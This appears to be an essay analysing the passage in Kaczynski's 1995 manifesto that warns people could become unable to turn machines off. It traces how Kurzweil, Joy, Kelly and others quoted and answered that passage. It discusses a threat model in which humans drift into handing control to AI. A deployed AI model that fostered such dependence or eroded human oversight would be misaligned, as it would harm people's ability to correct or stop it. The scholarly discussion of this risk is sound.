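# The Unabomber's warning that people could not turn the machines off, as quoted by Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy

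## The 1995 passage and its argument

*Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), commonly known as the Unabomber manifesto, is an essay of about 35,000 words by Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician and terrorist known as the Unabomber. He wrote it under the name FC, for "Freedom Club". Kaczynski argued that the Industrial Revolution had been a disaster for humanity and that a revolution should destroy the technological basis of modern society. In paragraphs 172 to 174, he considered a future in which machines outdo people at everything, and warned that people could come to depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted those paragraphs in 1999, as did the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have returned to them since.

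### Kaczynski and the publication of the manifesto

Kaczynski grew up in the Chicago area, entered Harvard at 16 and joined the mathematics faculty of the University of California, Berkeley, in 1967. He left after two years and later settled in a 10-by-14-foot cabin near Lincoln, Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 23 others, according to *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024) by the political theorist Sean Fleming. The FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) puts the number of injured at 24. The dead were Hugh Scrutton, who ran a computer shop; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, a timber-industry lobbyist. Kaczynski also threatened to blow up airliners in flight.

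In a 1971 journal entry, which prosecutors later used against him, Kaczynski called his motive "simply personal revenge" and denied any wish to act for the good of humanity. Fleming points out that in the same entry he named the scientific and bureaucratic establishment as the target, and concludes that hatred and ideology together motivated him. Kaczynski's lawyers argued, over his objections, that he was seriously mentally ill, and a defence psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed schizophrenia. Fleming accepts that he suffered from depression and anxiety but finds little evidence of psychosis or delusions. So there is no good reason to dismiss the manifesto as raving, though its argument could still be wrong.

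In 1995 Kaczynski sent the essay to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. He offered to stop the bombings if they printed it and, as Ole Martin Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, threatened to intensify the killings if they did not. Officials argued over whether printing it would mean giving in to a terrorist. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, and the attorney general, Janet Reno, approved publication, hoping a reader would recognise the author. The *Post* printed the full text in a supplement on 19 September and shared the cost with the *Times*.

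The plan worked. Thousands of people sent in names, according to the FBI, and one of them was David Kaczynski, whose wife had been the first to suspect his brother Ted. David supplied letters that Ted had written, and analysts compared their language with that of the manifesto. One match was an unusual form of a proverb. In paragraph 185, Ted wrote that you can't "eat your cake and have it too", whereas most people put "have" first. Agents arrested Ted on 3 April 1996, and in his cabin they found bomb parts, some 40,000 handwritten journal pages and a live bomb ready to mail. He pleaded guilty in January 1998, received a life sentence without parole, and died in a federal prison in June 2023, apparently by suicide.

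### Paragraphs 171 to 179

Much of the manifesto is about the harm industrial society already does and the suffering its breakdown would bring. In paragraph 171, Kaczynski supposes instead that the system survives the next several decades and that people get the bugs out of it, and he asks what it would be like. The next seven paragraphs go through the possibilities, all of which he wants the reader to find intolerable.

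In paragraph 172, Kaczynski assumes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that "can do all things better than human beings can do them". Vast, organised systems of machines would then presumably do all the work. He writes that people might either let the machines make all their own decisions without human oversight or keep control of them.

Paragraph 173 is about machines that make all their own decisions. Kaczynski declines to guess how they would behave and says only that humanity would be at their mercy. He then takes up the objection that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all power to machines. He replies that he is suggesting neither this nor that the machines "would willfully seize power". He expects people to drift into dependence by letting machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until people have no practical choice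 but to accept whatever the machines decide.

In paragraph 173, people could have a working off switch and still not use it, because of what would happen to them afterwards. The argument doesn't require the machines to want anything, deceive anyone or defend themselves. This makes it quite different from the story that many people associate with dangerous AI, in which machines rebel or resist being shut down.

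Paragraph 174 describes the grimmer of the two futures, in which people keep control of the machines. Kaczynski writes that the average man might still control his own car or personal computer, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. He thinks this is already so, but that better techniques would give the elite more power over everyone else, and that the elite would no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate the mass of humanity. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might keep everybody fed, healthy and busy with a hobby, and send the dissatisfied for treatment. Life would then have so little purpose that somebody would have to engineer away people's need for what Kaczynski calls the power process, which is setting goals, working for them and reaching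 them. He writes that such people might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a tiny elite would control large systems. Kaczynski bases it on the claim that one already does, and he does not discuss elected governments, wide ownership or other ways many people might share control. He also treats elite control and machine control as alternatives, though by his own reasoning in paragraph 173 they may not be. Members of an elite would have the same reason as anyone else to let machines decide, and could gradually become just as dependent on them.

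In paragraph 175 he supposes that AI fails and human work remains necessary. Machines would still take over the simpler tasks, creating a growing surplus of workers at the lower levels of ability, which he says was already visible in 1995. Those who kept their jobs would need ever more training and would have to be ever more reliable and docile, "like cells of a giant organism". In paragraph 176 he allows for a mixture of scenarios. Machines might do the important work while people shine each other's shoes, drive each other around in taxis and wait on each other's tables, a prospect he calls "thoroughly contemptible".

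In paragraph 177, Kaczynski concedes that this list does not exhaust the possibilities, but he can think of no plausible scenario that is more palatable. He thinks it overwhelmingly probable that, if the system lasts another 40 to 100 years, individuals will depend more than ever on large organisations and engineering will significantly shape their physical and mental qualities. He expects genetic engineering to transform humans and other organisms beyond recognition within a few centuries. His reason, given in paragraph 178, is that technology is creating surroundings to which natural selection has not adapted people, so they must either be re-engineered or adapt through a long and painful process of selection.

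Paragraph 179 is a single sentence: "It would be better to dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences." To support this conclusion, the eight paragraphs before it would have to show that every future in which the system survives is bad, including any that Kaczynski did not think of, and that all of them are worse than the collapse. His main argument for the first claim is that he cannot imagine anything better.

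Kaczynski does not pretend that the collapse would be mild. In paragraph 3 he had written that the bigger the system grows, the more disastrous its breakdown will be, so that it "had best break down sooner rather than later". The warning about dependence supports his call for revolution because, if switching off the machines becomes more and more harmful until it amounts to suicide, opponents of the system have a deadline. But switching them off would already do enormous harm. In paragraph 184 the survivors live as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters, and Fleming quotes a later paragraph in which Kaczynski accepts that the world's population "necessarily will decrease" once industry is gone. In a letter of 2009 he said he would rather see a world with a thousandth of its present population. He thus proposes to accept much of what paragraph 173 presents as a horror, that people could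 not survive the loss of their machines.

### The argument of paragraph 173, step by step

A reader can take the reasoning about dependence without the revolution. Set out in order, Kaczynski's argument has five steps.

1. As society's problems become more complex and machines more intelligent, machine-made decisions bring better results than human ones. This is a prediction. Paragraph 172 simply assumes it for the end of the process, when machines do everything better, but the drift begins long before that, and until then it has to come true for one kind of decision after another.
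2. People let machines make more and more of their decisions. This is a prediction too, about human behaviour, and Kaczynski gives a single cause for it: people do this "simply because" the results are better.
3. The decisions needed to keep the system running become so complex that people cannot make them intelligently. This is again a prediction, and a hedged one. Such a stage, he writes, "may be reached".
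4. The machines are then in effective control. This is an inference. If somebody has to make these decisions and only the machines can, people are in no position to overrule them.
5. People cannot turn the machines off, because doing so would amount to suicide. This is an inference as well, from people's inability to run the system themselves and from the assumption that their lives depend on its running.

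Kaczynski's wording follows the same division. He says that humanity "might" drift into dependence and that the stage "may" come, but that once it has come the machines "will be" in effective control and people "won't be able" to turn them off. He is unsure whether the stage will come but confident about what would follow if it did, and a reader can doubt either claim separately.

The prediction about complexity matters more to the argument than it may seem to, because it does not follow from delegation. People might hand over a task for years and still be able to take it back, just as someone who always uses a calculator can usually still add. The handover becomes permanent only if the task outgrows people or people lose the skill. Kaczynski mentions only the first possibility. Loss of skill could also make the handover permanent, and arguably sooner, since the decisions would not have to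 be beyond human ability in principle.

Kaczynski also leaves competition out of paragraph 173, where people hand over decisions only because machines get better results. If a firm or country that refuses to delegate loses ground to those that do, people may hand over decisions even when they would prefer not to. He describes this kind of pressure in paragraph 195, where he calls nationalism "a great promoter of technology" and discusses the fear of falling behind other countries.

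A different objection to the step to effective control is that people who cannot make a decision may still be able to judge how it turned out. Patients who could never choose their own treatment can often tell whether it is working, and can change doctors if it is not. People who depended on machines might keep similar control if they could recognise bad results in time and had an alternative. Kaczynski's inference holds only where one of those conditions fails, as may well happen when a decision's effects take years to appear or when every available machine makes the same mistake.

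Finally, "suicide" assumes that people would turn off all the machines at once. A society that could not survive that might still manage to withdraw its machines over twenty years, or to keep the simpler ones and retire the rest. The passage does not discuss slow or partial withdrawal. To rule it out, Kaczynski would need to show that people could not rebuild their own capacity even with time and warning. Reasoning from 1995 cannot settle whether any of this holds for the AI that people use now, because that is a question of fact.

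### Butler, Weizenbaum and Ellul

The idea that people might be unable to live without their machines was well over a century old when Kaczynski used it. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller visits a country whose people have destroyed most of their machinery and reads the treatise that persuaded them to do it. Its author reckons that if people lost every machine, including knives, levers and clothing, and the knowledge to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. He also writes that the machine, as servant, "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Since people cannot do without machines altogether, he recommends destroying as many as they can spare, and the Erewhonians scrap every invention of the previous 271 years. It is hard to say how far Butler meant any of this, but the treatise already contains the dependence on machines, the gradual loss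 of mastery and even the proposal to act before things get worse.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, applied the idea to computers. In the 1960s he had written Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it alarmed him how readily people believed that it understood them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a passage that Nicholas Carr (2008) quotes in *Eliza's World*, Weizenbaum wrote that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". He admitted that this was virtually a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into some activities may be an irreversible commitment. He argued that postwar society had not needed the computer to survive, but that American government, business and industry embraced it uncritically and so made it essential to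 the survival of society in the form that the computer had helped to shape.

That last qualification makes Weizenbaum's claim more careful than Kaczynski's. In his account, a particular form of society would die without the computer, but people might outlive it, however badly. Kaczynski loses this distinction when he calls turning the machines off "suicide". But Weizenbaum's book does contain something close to Kaczynski's step about complexity. As David Berry notes in *The Limits of Computation* (2023), Weizenbaum described systems that people had built to aid their decisions, which outgrew their users' understanding but became indispensable.

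In the discussion that followed Carr's essay, Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, replaced "computer" with "printing" throughout Weizenbaum's passage. He found that it still read as true, and thought "writing" or "the alphabet" would have worked as well. People had come to depend on all of these and were better off for it, he argued, so a technology being indispensable and irreversible is not by itself a reason to worry. This seems right as a reply to the passage Carr quotes. It is a weaker reply to paragraph 173, which is about handing decisions over to machines, because people who depend on printing still decide what to print.

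None of this shows that Kaczynski took the idea from Butler or Weizenbaum. Fleming, who worked through the journals, drafts and letters in two university archives, warns that similar wording can make a false claim of influence look plausible. He bases his own findings on what Kaczynski can be shown to have read. He traces the power process to the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman, and the ideal of "wild nature" to the environmental historian Roderick Nash. The idea that society trains people too thoroughly in its norms appears to come from the biologist René Dubos. Fleming names the French sociologist Jacques Ellul as the main source for the critique of technology.

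Ellul's *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, is about what he called technique, meaning every method people adopt for its efficiency, whether or not it involves a machine. He argued that once a more efficient method exists, it displaces the others almost automatically, so nobody really chooses it. Paragraph 173 looks like a special case of this. The more efficient method is to let machines decide, and people adopt it "simply because" it brings better results, without ever voting to give up control.

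Kaczynski had corresponded with Ellul, but the two drew very different conclusions. Ellul belonged to the left and counted Marx among his main influences, and Yad Vashem honoured him for helping to save French Jews during the Holocaust. An essay on The Society Pages, a sociology site, complains that Kaczynski egregiously misused Ellul's ideas. *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023), in Mosaic, summarises Stephen Hayward's reassessment of the manifesto. Hayward is more willing to grant that Kaczynski's views on technology were "neither original nor wholly ill-founded". He adds that Ellul, who had published the same kind of critique decades earlier, never became an anti-technology radical.

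## How Kurzweil and Joy quoted the passage, 1999 to 2000

Ray Kurzweil, who had made his name with a machine that read print aloud to blind people, was optimistic about the future of computers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that computers would reach the memory capacity and speed of the human brain by around 2020, and that people would eventually merge with them. Despite this optimism, he included three paragraphs by the Unabomber in the book.

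### Kurzweil's chapter "1999"

Kurzweil quotes the passage in a chapter about what computers could already do, which he begins by imagining that they all stop. In 1960, he writes, few people would have noticed, though a few thousand scientists would have waited longer for their printouts. In 1999 electric power would fail first, and then almost everything else. Only quite old cars would run, telephones and television would go dead, and people could not get their money out of the bank. Kurzweil thought the computers really had "their figurative hands on our plug", although many people took comfort in still having a hand on the computers' "plug".

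Kurzweil's conclusion is close to the sentence about turning the machines off that ends paragraph 173, but he based it on the computers of 1999, which he called "dependable, docile, and dumb". He expected computers to stay dependable but not docile or dumb. He did not estimate how long the breakdown caused by stopping them would last or how many people would survive it. His example therefore shows how far computers had spread through society, but not that stopping them would amount to suicide.

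The passage comes near the end of the chapter, under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge". The Luddites were English workers who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, and people have since used the name for anyone opposed to new technology. Kurzweil starts the quotation, "First let us postulate", directly after the heading, without an introduction, and names Theodore Kaczynski only below the last line.

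Kurzweil put Kaczynski's name under the passage. He named him again after a short history of the Luddites, this time with the title of the manifesto and the word "Unabomber". But by Joy's account, readers of the book had to turn the page to discover who had written the passage.

Kurzweil probably didn't mean to mislead readers by naming Kaczynski only after the passage. He does the same with remarks by the computer pioneer An Wang and the writer George Gilder at the start of the chapter, and with remarks by Claude Debussy and others at the start of a later section. Those quotations are only a few lines long, whereas Kaczynski's is long enough for a reader to mistake it for Kurzweil's own prose. Kaczynski wrote "we" because he was pretending to be a group, but many authors write "we" too, which makes the mistake easier.

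Kurzweil also stopped quoting at paragraph 174, so his readers saw Kaczynski's forecast but not his call for revolution or his conclusion that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system".

Kurzweil's answer to the forecast draws on his history of the Luddites. He argues that automation removes low-skilled jobs and creates more jobs that require greater skill. About a third of Americans had jobs in 1870, and about two thirds in 1998. Eventually, though, he thinks jobs would require more skill than education could provide, and people would have to merge with their technology to keep up. If this worked, it might answer Kaczynski's argument that society would become too complex for people to run, because people with enhanced minds could still understand the decisions involved. But it would make the machines even harder to turn off, since people who thought partly with them would lose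 part of their minds. Refusing the enhancement would not be much of an escape either. Kurzweil expected that by 2099 people without neural implants would be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with those who had them.

### The dialogue at the end of the chapter

Kurzweil ends the chapter by talking with an imagined reader. The reader recalls Kurzweil's earlier remark about all the computers stopping and asks whether we are "already there". He answers that we are there in our dependence on the machines, but not yet in their intelligence.

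Paragraph 173 blurs the difference between people being unable to turn machines off and machines being in effective control. A power company in 1999 might have been unable to run without computers while its engineers still decided what the computers should do. Kurzweil's imagined breakdown therefore supports Kaczynski's claim that people could not turn the machines off, but it is not evidence that decisions will become too complex for people. *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, a 1996 article by Fulano in the radical magazine *Fifth Estate*, had quoted the same sentence and objected that people were already dependent on machines.

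When the reader calls the quotation surprising, Kurzweil supplies the word "coherent". Others had described the manifesto similarly. McFadden (1995), in *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand*, called it "closely reasoned" on the day the *Post* printed it, and Kurzweil cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who found its language "clear, precise and calm".

The reader then asks why Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski, and complains that using a murderer as the Luddites' spokesman discredits them. Kurzweil calls the objection legitimate. He first defends the quotation as an example of violent Ludditism, which he thinks could well return in the coming century. The reader doubts that this was the whole reason, and Kurzweil admits he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with.

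Kurzweil's main example is Kaczynski's argument that people cannot keep the good parts of modern technology without the bad. Kaczynski cites medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a society rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil writes "So far, so good", and disagrees only with the judgement that the bad parts outweigh the good. He believes the gains are worth the risk, but admits that this is a belief he cannot easily demonstrate. The gain he cares about most is the expansion of the human mind, which he calls a spiritual quest. He answers "Yeah, basically" when the reader asks whether we are to risk the survival of the human race for that.

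Kurzweil conceded more here than he needed to. The medical example shows that advanced medicine needs a great deal of other technology, not that it needs all of it, and a country can have antibiotics without having germ weapons. He also seems to take some of this back at the end of the dialogue, where he says that nobody is going to stop technology but that people can shape it and channel its direction. That would be hard if they had to accept the bad parts along with the good.

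### Joy's meeting with Kurzweil and his essay

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had helped to create widely used software, including the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired*, dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of such robots as science fiction and was taken aback to hear someone he respected argue that they were a near-term possibility. (Their disagreement doesn't affect paragraph 173, since people could come to depend on machines that were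 not conscious.)

Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of the book. Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers, and he was most troubled by the passage under "The New Luddite Challenge". He reprints all three paragraphs in the essay with Kurzweil's heading, introduces them only as a "dystopian scenario" from Kurzweil's book, and reveals afterwards that Kaczynski wrote them. Readers of *Wired* therefore read the passage before learning who wrote it, much as Joy's friends did. They could easily have assumed that the heading was Kaczynski's too, though the section is called "The Future" in the manifesto.

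Joy had personal reasons to recoil from Kaczynski's name. In 1993 one of Kaczynski's bombs gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. Two years later Kaczynski wrote to mock Gelernter, telling him that people resented "techno-nerds like you" and that anyone with brains would not have opened the package, according to Howard Kurtz's report in the *Post*. Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. Gelernter called the newspapers' decision to print the manifesto a tough call but said he would have advised against it, and Joy endorses that view in a note.

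Even so, Joy writes that calling Kaczynski a Luddite does not dismiss his argument, and that he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". Joy's concession is narrower than Kurzweil's. He does not endorse the whole manifesto or mention the inseparability claim, and he insists that he is not a Luddite.

### What the missing name did to readers

Joy began handing friends the book, letting them read the quotation and watching their faces as they found out who had written it. He does not report how many friends he tried this on, what they said or whether any changed their minds about the argument. The name surprised at least Joy, but we can't tell from his account how much it altered anyone's judgement.

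In the dialogue, Kurzweil suggests that people have two conflicting reactions to a terrorist's name. One is that the acts were evil and crazy, so the thesis must be too. The other is that a man who went to such extremes must feel very strongly, so perhaps a more moderate version of his views is legitimate. Kurzweil thinks the second reaction helps explain why terrorism works, while his imagined reader thinks terrorism merely discredits the cause. On either view, the name affects how willing people are to accept a statement but doesn't change what it means.

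The psychologist Solomon Asch argued in *The doctrine of suggestion, prestige and imitation in social psychology* (1948) that a statement's meaning can change with the name attached to it. In an earlier experiment, people had agreed more with Thomas Jefferson's remark that a little rebellion now and then is a good thing when it was attributed to him than when it was attributed to Lenin. The obvious explanation was that Jefferson's prestige had swayed them. Asch gave students the remark under one name or the other and asked them what it meant. Those who saw Jefferson's name tended to take "rebellion" as political agitation or peaceful change, while those who saw Lenin's tended to take it as violent revolution. Asch concluded that the name had changed what people were judging, so those who disagreed with "Lenin" had not necessarily rejected an idea they would have accepted from Jefferson.

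A reader who turns the page in Kurzweil's book and learns that Kaczynski wrote the passage may reinterpret it in a similar way. The warning that people will have "no practical choice" but to accept the machines' decisions sounds like an engineering problem when it seems to come from an inventor, but like a reason to wreck the machines when it comes from Kaczynski. The phrase "soft-hearted liberals" in paragraph 174 could pass for a mild joke by Kurzweil, but it seems less like one once the reader knows that Kaczynski's manifesto begins with a long attack on leftists. Still, I expect the effect to be weaker here than in Asch's study.

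Jefferson's remark is short and vague, but in paragraph 173 Kaczynski explains his reasoning and expressly denies that the machines would seize power, so readers rely less on the author's name to interpret the passage. Knowing the name probably affects what readers think he wants done more than how they understand the steps of his argument.

Joy's friends read the passage in a book by Kurzweil, a celebrated inventor, and presumably credited it to him until they turned the page. Joy was also watching them, and a friend who saw that he was waiting for a reaction may have given one to oblige him. Asch, in *Opinion and social pressure* (1955), raised a similar doubt about earlier experiments on suggestion, wondering whether people had really changed their opinions or had given the answers they thought good subjects should give.

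The opening pages of *Technological Slavery*, a collection of Kaczynski's writings, include Joy's sentence about handing people Kurzweil's book. Joy's anecdote thus helps to recommend Kaczynski's work, although Joy was a friend of Gelernter, whom Kaczynski had bombed.

### Differences in the wording

The wording of the sentence varies between sources. In a transcription of the supplement that The Washington Post (1995) printed on 19 September, people will not be able to "just turn the machine off", in the singular. Kurzweil and Joy both have "machines", as does the *Post*'s online text of Kaczynski's manifesto, which includes corrections the paper printed three days later. The singular may therefore be a misprint that the *Post* corrected, or a mistake in the transcription, which has other typing errors. Kaczynski almost certainly meant the plural, because he wrote later in the sentence that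 people will be dependent on "them".

Kurzweil's and Joy's versions both differ from the two *Post* texts in the same few other small ways. They omit an "as" before "machines become more and more intelligent" and have "all the power" instead of "all power". They also say people will let machines make "more of their decisions", where the *Post* has "more and more", which slightly weakens the sense of a gradual process but leaves the argument intact. Kurzweil may have copied a faulty version. In *The Road to Revolution*, Kaczynski complained that, as far as he knew, all earlier published versions contained numerous errors, including missing parts of sentences. Joy's text also differs from Kurzweil's in a couple of places in paragraph 174, but the meaning is the same.

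### From dependence to relinquishment

Joy soon moves on from dependence. He first treats the passage as a case of unintended consequences, like the overuse of antibiotics, which produced resistant bacteria. He then calls *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". Moravec compares people to the marsupials of South America, which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. He argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, though governments could delay this by taxing the robots' output.

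Moravec's future is as grim as Kaczynski's, but for a different reason. In paragraph 173, people keep the machines running because they cannot live without them, whereas in Moravec's account the machines' industries drive up prices until people cannot afford to live. His account is closer to paragraph 174, where the masses have become superfluous, except that it does not take a human elite to get rid of them.

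Joy also took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that Kurzweil's merger of people and robots would come gradually and that people would get used to it. Hillis seems to have been at peace with this, but Joy was not reassured. Kaczynski had also expected people to lose control through gradual changes that they got used to, though Joy does not make this connection.

Joy thinks the most dangerous feature of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics is that their products could copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he writes, but "one bot can become many". He fears engineered plagues and tiny replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but knowledge alone might be enough to make these newer weapons, so small groups or even individuals could cause mass destruction. Having quoted Kaczynski's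 warning about machines, Joy now uses him as an example of this danger, remarking that we are lucky he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

Joy rejects escape into space because it would leave most people behind and the trouble might follow those who left. He also rejects defensive shields, which would come too late or be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The only realistic alternative he sees is relinquishment, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cites as precedents the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons and the later conventions of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, and inspectors would check compliance in laboratories and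 online. Joy concedes that this would be harder than policing weapons programmes, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit and would resist the loss of secrecy.

Relinquishment is a reasonable response to the threat of an engineered plague, since nobody can release a pathogen that nobody knows how to make. It is a much weaker response to dependence on machines. The machines in paragraph 173 do what people want, and people hand over decisions because the results are good. Inspectors would have no forbidden weapon to find, and by Kurzweil's account society already depended on computers that were far from intelligent. A ban on developing human-level machines might prevent the last stage, when decisions become too complex for people, but it would not stop people from relying more and more on the machines they already had.

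Joy's essay comes closest to the drift Kaczynski described in its history of the atomic bomb. The physicists began work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany's defeat, and Joy thinks the most likely reason was the momentum that had built up. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that the United States dropped the bomb because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". As in Kaczynski's passage, people went along with a process that no one had deliberately chosen, but in this case they could still have halted it and survived.

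## Replies and later uses, 2000 to 2026

Most early replies to Joy were about relinquishment, his proposal to stop developing the most dangerous technologies. Few of his critics addressed Kaczynski's warning about dependence, though some of their arguments are relevant to it.

### Whether people can keep the good parts without the bad

Kurzweil answered Joy in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He agreed that self-replicating technologies were feasible and dangerous, and wrote that he often defended Joy against sceptics. But he objected to giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology because it consisted of countless separate projects, all making things smaller. A ban would drive the research underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on deadly expertise. It would also deny treatments to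 the sick, and any company or country that gave up technological progress would commit "economic suicide". When George Gilder and Richard Vigilante attacked Joy's essay in *The American Spectator* in 2001, Kurzweil replied to them too, and again opposed giving up whole fields.

To show how entangled technologies are, Kurzweil quoted "one observer" as writing that people cannot get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep only the good ones. He then revealed, much as he had in his book, that the observer was Kaczynski. Kaczynski had used this claim to argue that people must get rid of modern technology altogether, while Kurzweil used it to argue that they must keep it and manage the dangers. If the claim is true, Joy is also wrong, because relinquishment works only if people can give up a dangerous technology and keep the rest.

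Neither Kaczynski nor Kurzweil held to the claim as Kurzweil quoted it. Elsewhere in the manifesto, Kaczynski wrote only that people who want to keep some technology must keep "MOST" of it, and he was willing to let the survivors of his revolution have water wheels and blacksmiths. Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which tiny machines would have to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. He hoped each measure would remove a bad part and keep the good ones, so he and Joy disagreed about how large a part people could remove. Countries had signed treaties against biological weapons without giving up biology, which gave Joy a good precedent.

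The inseparability claim also matters less to paragraph 173 than it may seem to, because the claim is about what a technology needs to exist, while the paragraph is about what people let machines decide. A hospital may need all of modern industry to run a computer that reads scans, but its doctors can still choose the treatment. Kurzweil's remark about economic suicide helps Kaczynski's argument more, because it adds competition, which Kaczynski left out of paragraph 173. A hospital or company that keeps its people in charge may lose out to one that does not.

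Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people can manage the dangers. He put the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers, and credited the defences developed in response. He admitted that viruses are rarely deadly, but expected people to respond far more intensely to a deadly threat. His argument is reassuring only if people survive the first attack. It does not apply to dependence on machines, because nothing goes wrong that would alert anyone, and because automating the defences gives machines one more task.

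### Whether society can slow technology down

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had left people out of his forecast. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they compared him with the futurists of the 1950s who had expected a nuclear power plant in every home. Those futurists had looked only at the technology and did not foresee the protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties that greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they added that experts in 1974 had predicted some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100 by then.

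Their more recent example was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. But within a few years there were boycotts, lawsuits and farmers uprooting their crops. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination it caused.

These cases show that people can stop a technology they fear or dislike. In paragraph 173, people like what the machines do, and it is hard to imagine them boycotting decisions that keep turning out well. People who refused nuclear power could also burn coal and gas instead, but at Kaczynski's last stage they have no alternative. Brown and Duguid do identify a gap in his earlier stages, where people are motivated only by better results and have no institutions. Courts, professional bodies and governments could require people to keep making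 certain decisions, or at least to stay in practice, long before the machines became indispensable.

Brown and Duguid also argued that some prophecies fail partly because they stir people to act. They cited Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to starvation, and H. G. Wells, who predicted that technology would crush society. On this view, a warning that works will later look like a false alarm, so it is hard to judge Joy's warning by what happened next.

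The United States started a national nanotechnology programme in 2000 but never pursued the self-assembling machines that Joy feared. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, the policy writer James Pethokoukis suggests that concerns like Joy's may be why. He regrets the outcome, since he thinks such machines might have ended poverty. But he offers no direct evidence that Joy's essay had this effect, and the machines may have been too hard to build.

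Part of Brown and Duguid's reply is out of date. They reassured readers that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. AI systems now converse fluently, and in November 2026 one of them, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous problems in mathematics. Brown and Duguid's argument about institutions does not depend on machines staying limited, though they took comfort in it partly because they believed machines would.

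### Whether technology takes away freedom

Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who had compared dependence on computers with dependence on printing, conceded far more to Kaczynski than Brown and Duguid did. In *The Unabomber Was Right*, a 2009 post on his blog, The Technium, he agreed that technology forms a single system that preserves and extends itself and pushes people in directions they did not choose. He quoted paragraph 173 and found it "hard to argue against". He wrote that autopilots already flew aeroplanes and algorithms ran electrical grids, and that turning such services off was not an option.

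Kelly disputed the claim that technology takes away freedom. He argued that Kaczynski could do what he liked in his cabin, such as hoe his potatoes at any hour, but had few options, while Kelly himself could hear a lecture on number theory one day and walk in Death Valley the next. He pointed out that people all over the world leave huts much like Kaczynski's for the city, knowing what they will miss, because they expect more choices there. He added that even Kaczynski bought his boots, buckets and much of his food from the civilisation he wanted to destroy, and that its collapse would kill billions.

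Kelly's argument is a strong reply to the call for revolution but a weaker one to paragraph 173. He measures freedom by the number of options people have, but someone could have thousands of options while machines make every decision that determines what those options are. He also treats people's continued embrace of technology as proof that they have judged it worthwhile. Yet he had just agreed with Kaczynski that optional technologies can become compulsory, as cars did. Once people can no longer refuse something, their use of it does not show that they want it. The migrants are better evidence because they have tried both ways of life, but they are choosing between a village and a city, which is different from choosing between human and machine decisions.

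In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Ole Martin Moen examines the values behind the manifesto and argues that Kaczynski reaches his conclusion only by counting harms in a peculiar way. Kaczynski admits that disease threatened people before industry, but says they could accept it stoically. He does not allow that people in industrial societies could be stoical about bureaucracy. He also admits that the law lets anyone live in the wild, as he did, but replies that society destroys the value of this freedom by granting it. By these standards, Moen observes, technology will always be judged harmful. If its benefits count for almost nothing and its harms count in full, any amount of suffering is justified to get rid of industry. Moen rejects both the standards and the terrorism Kaczynski used them to justify.

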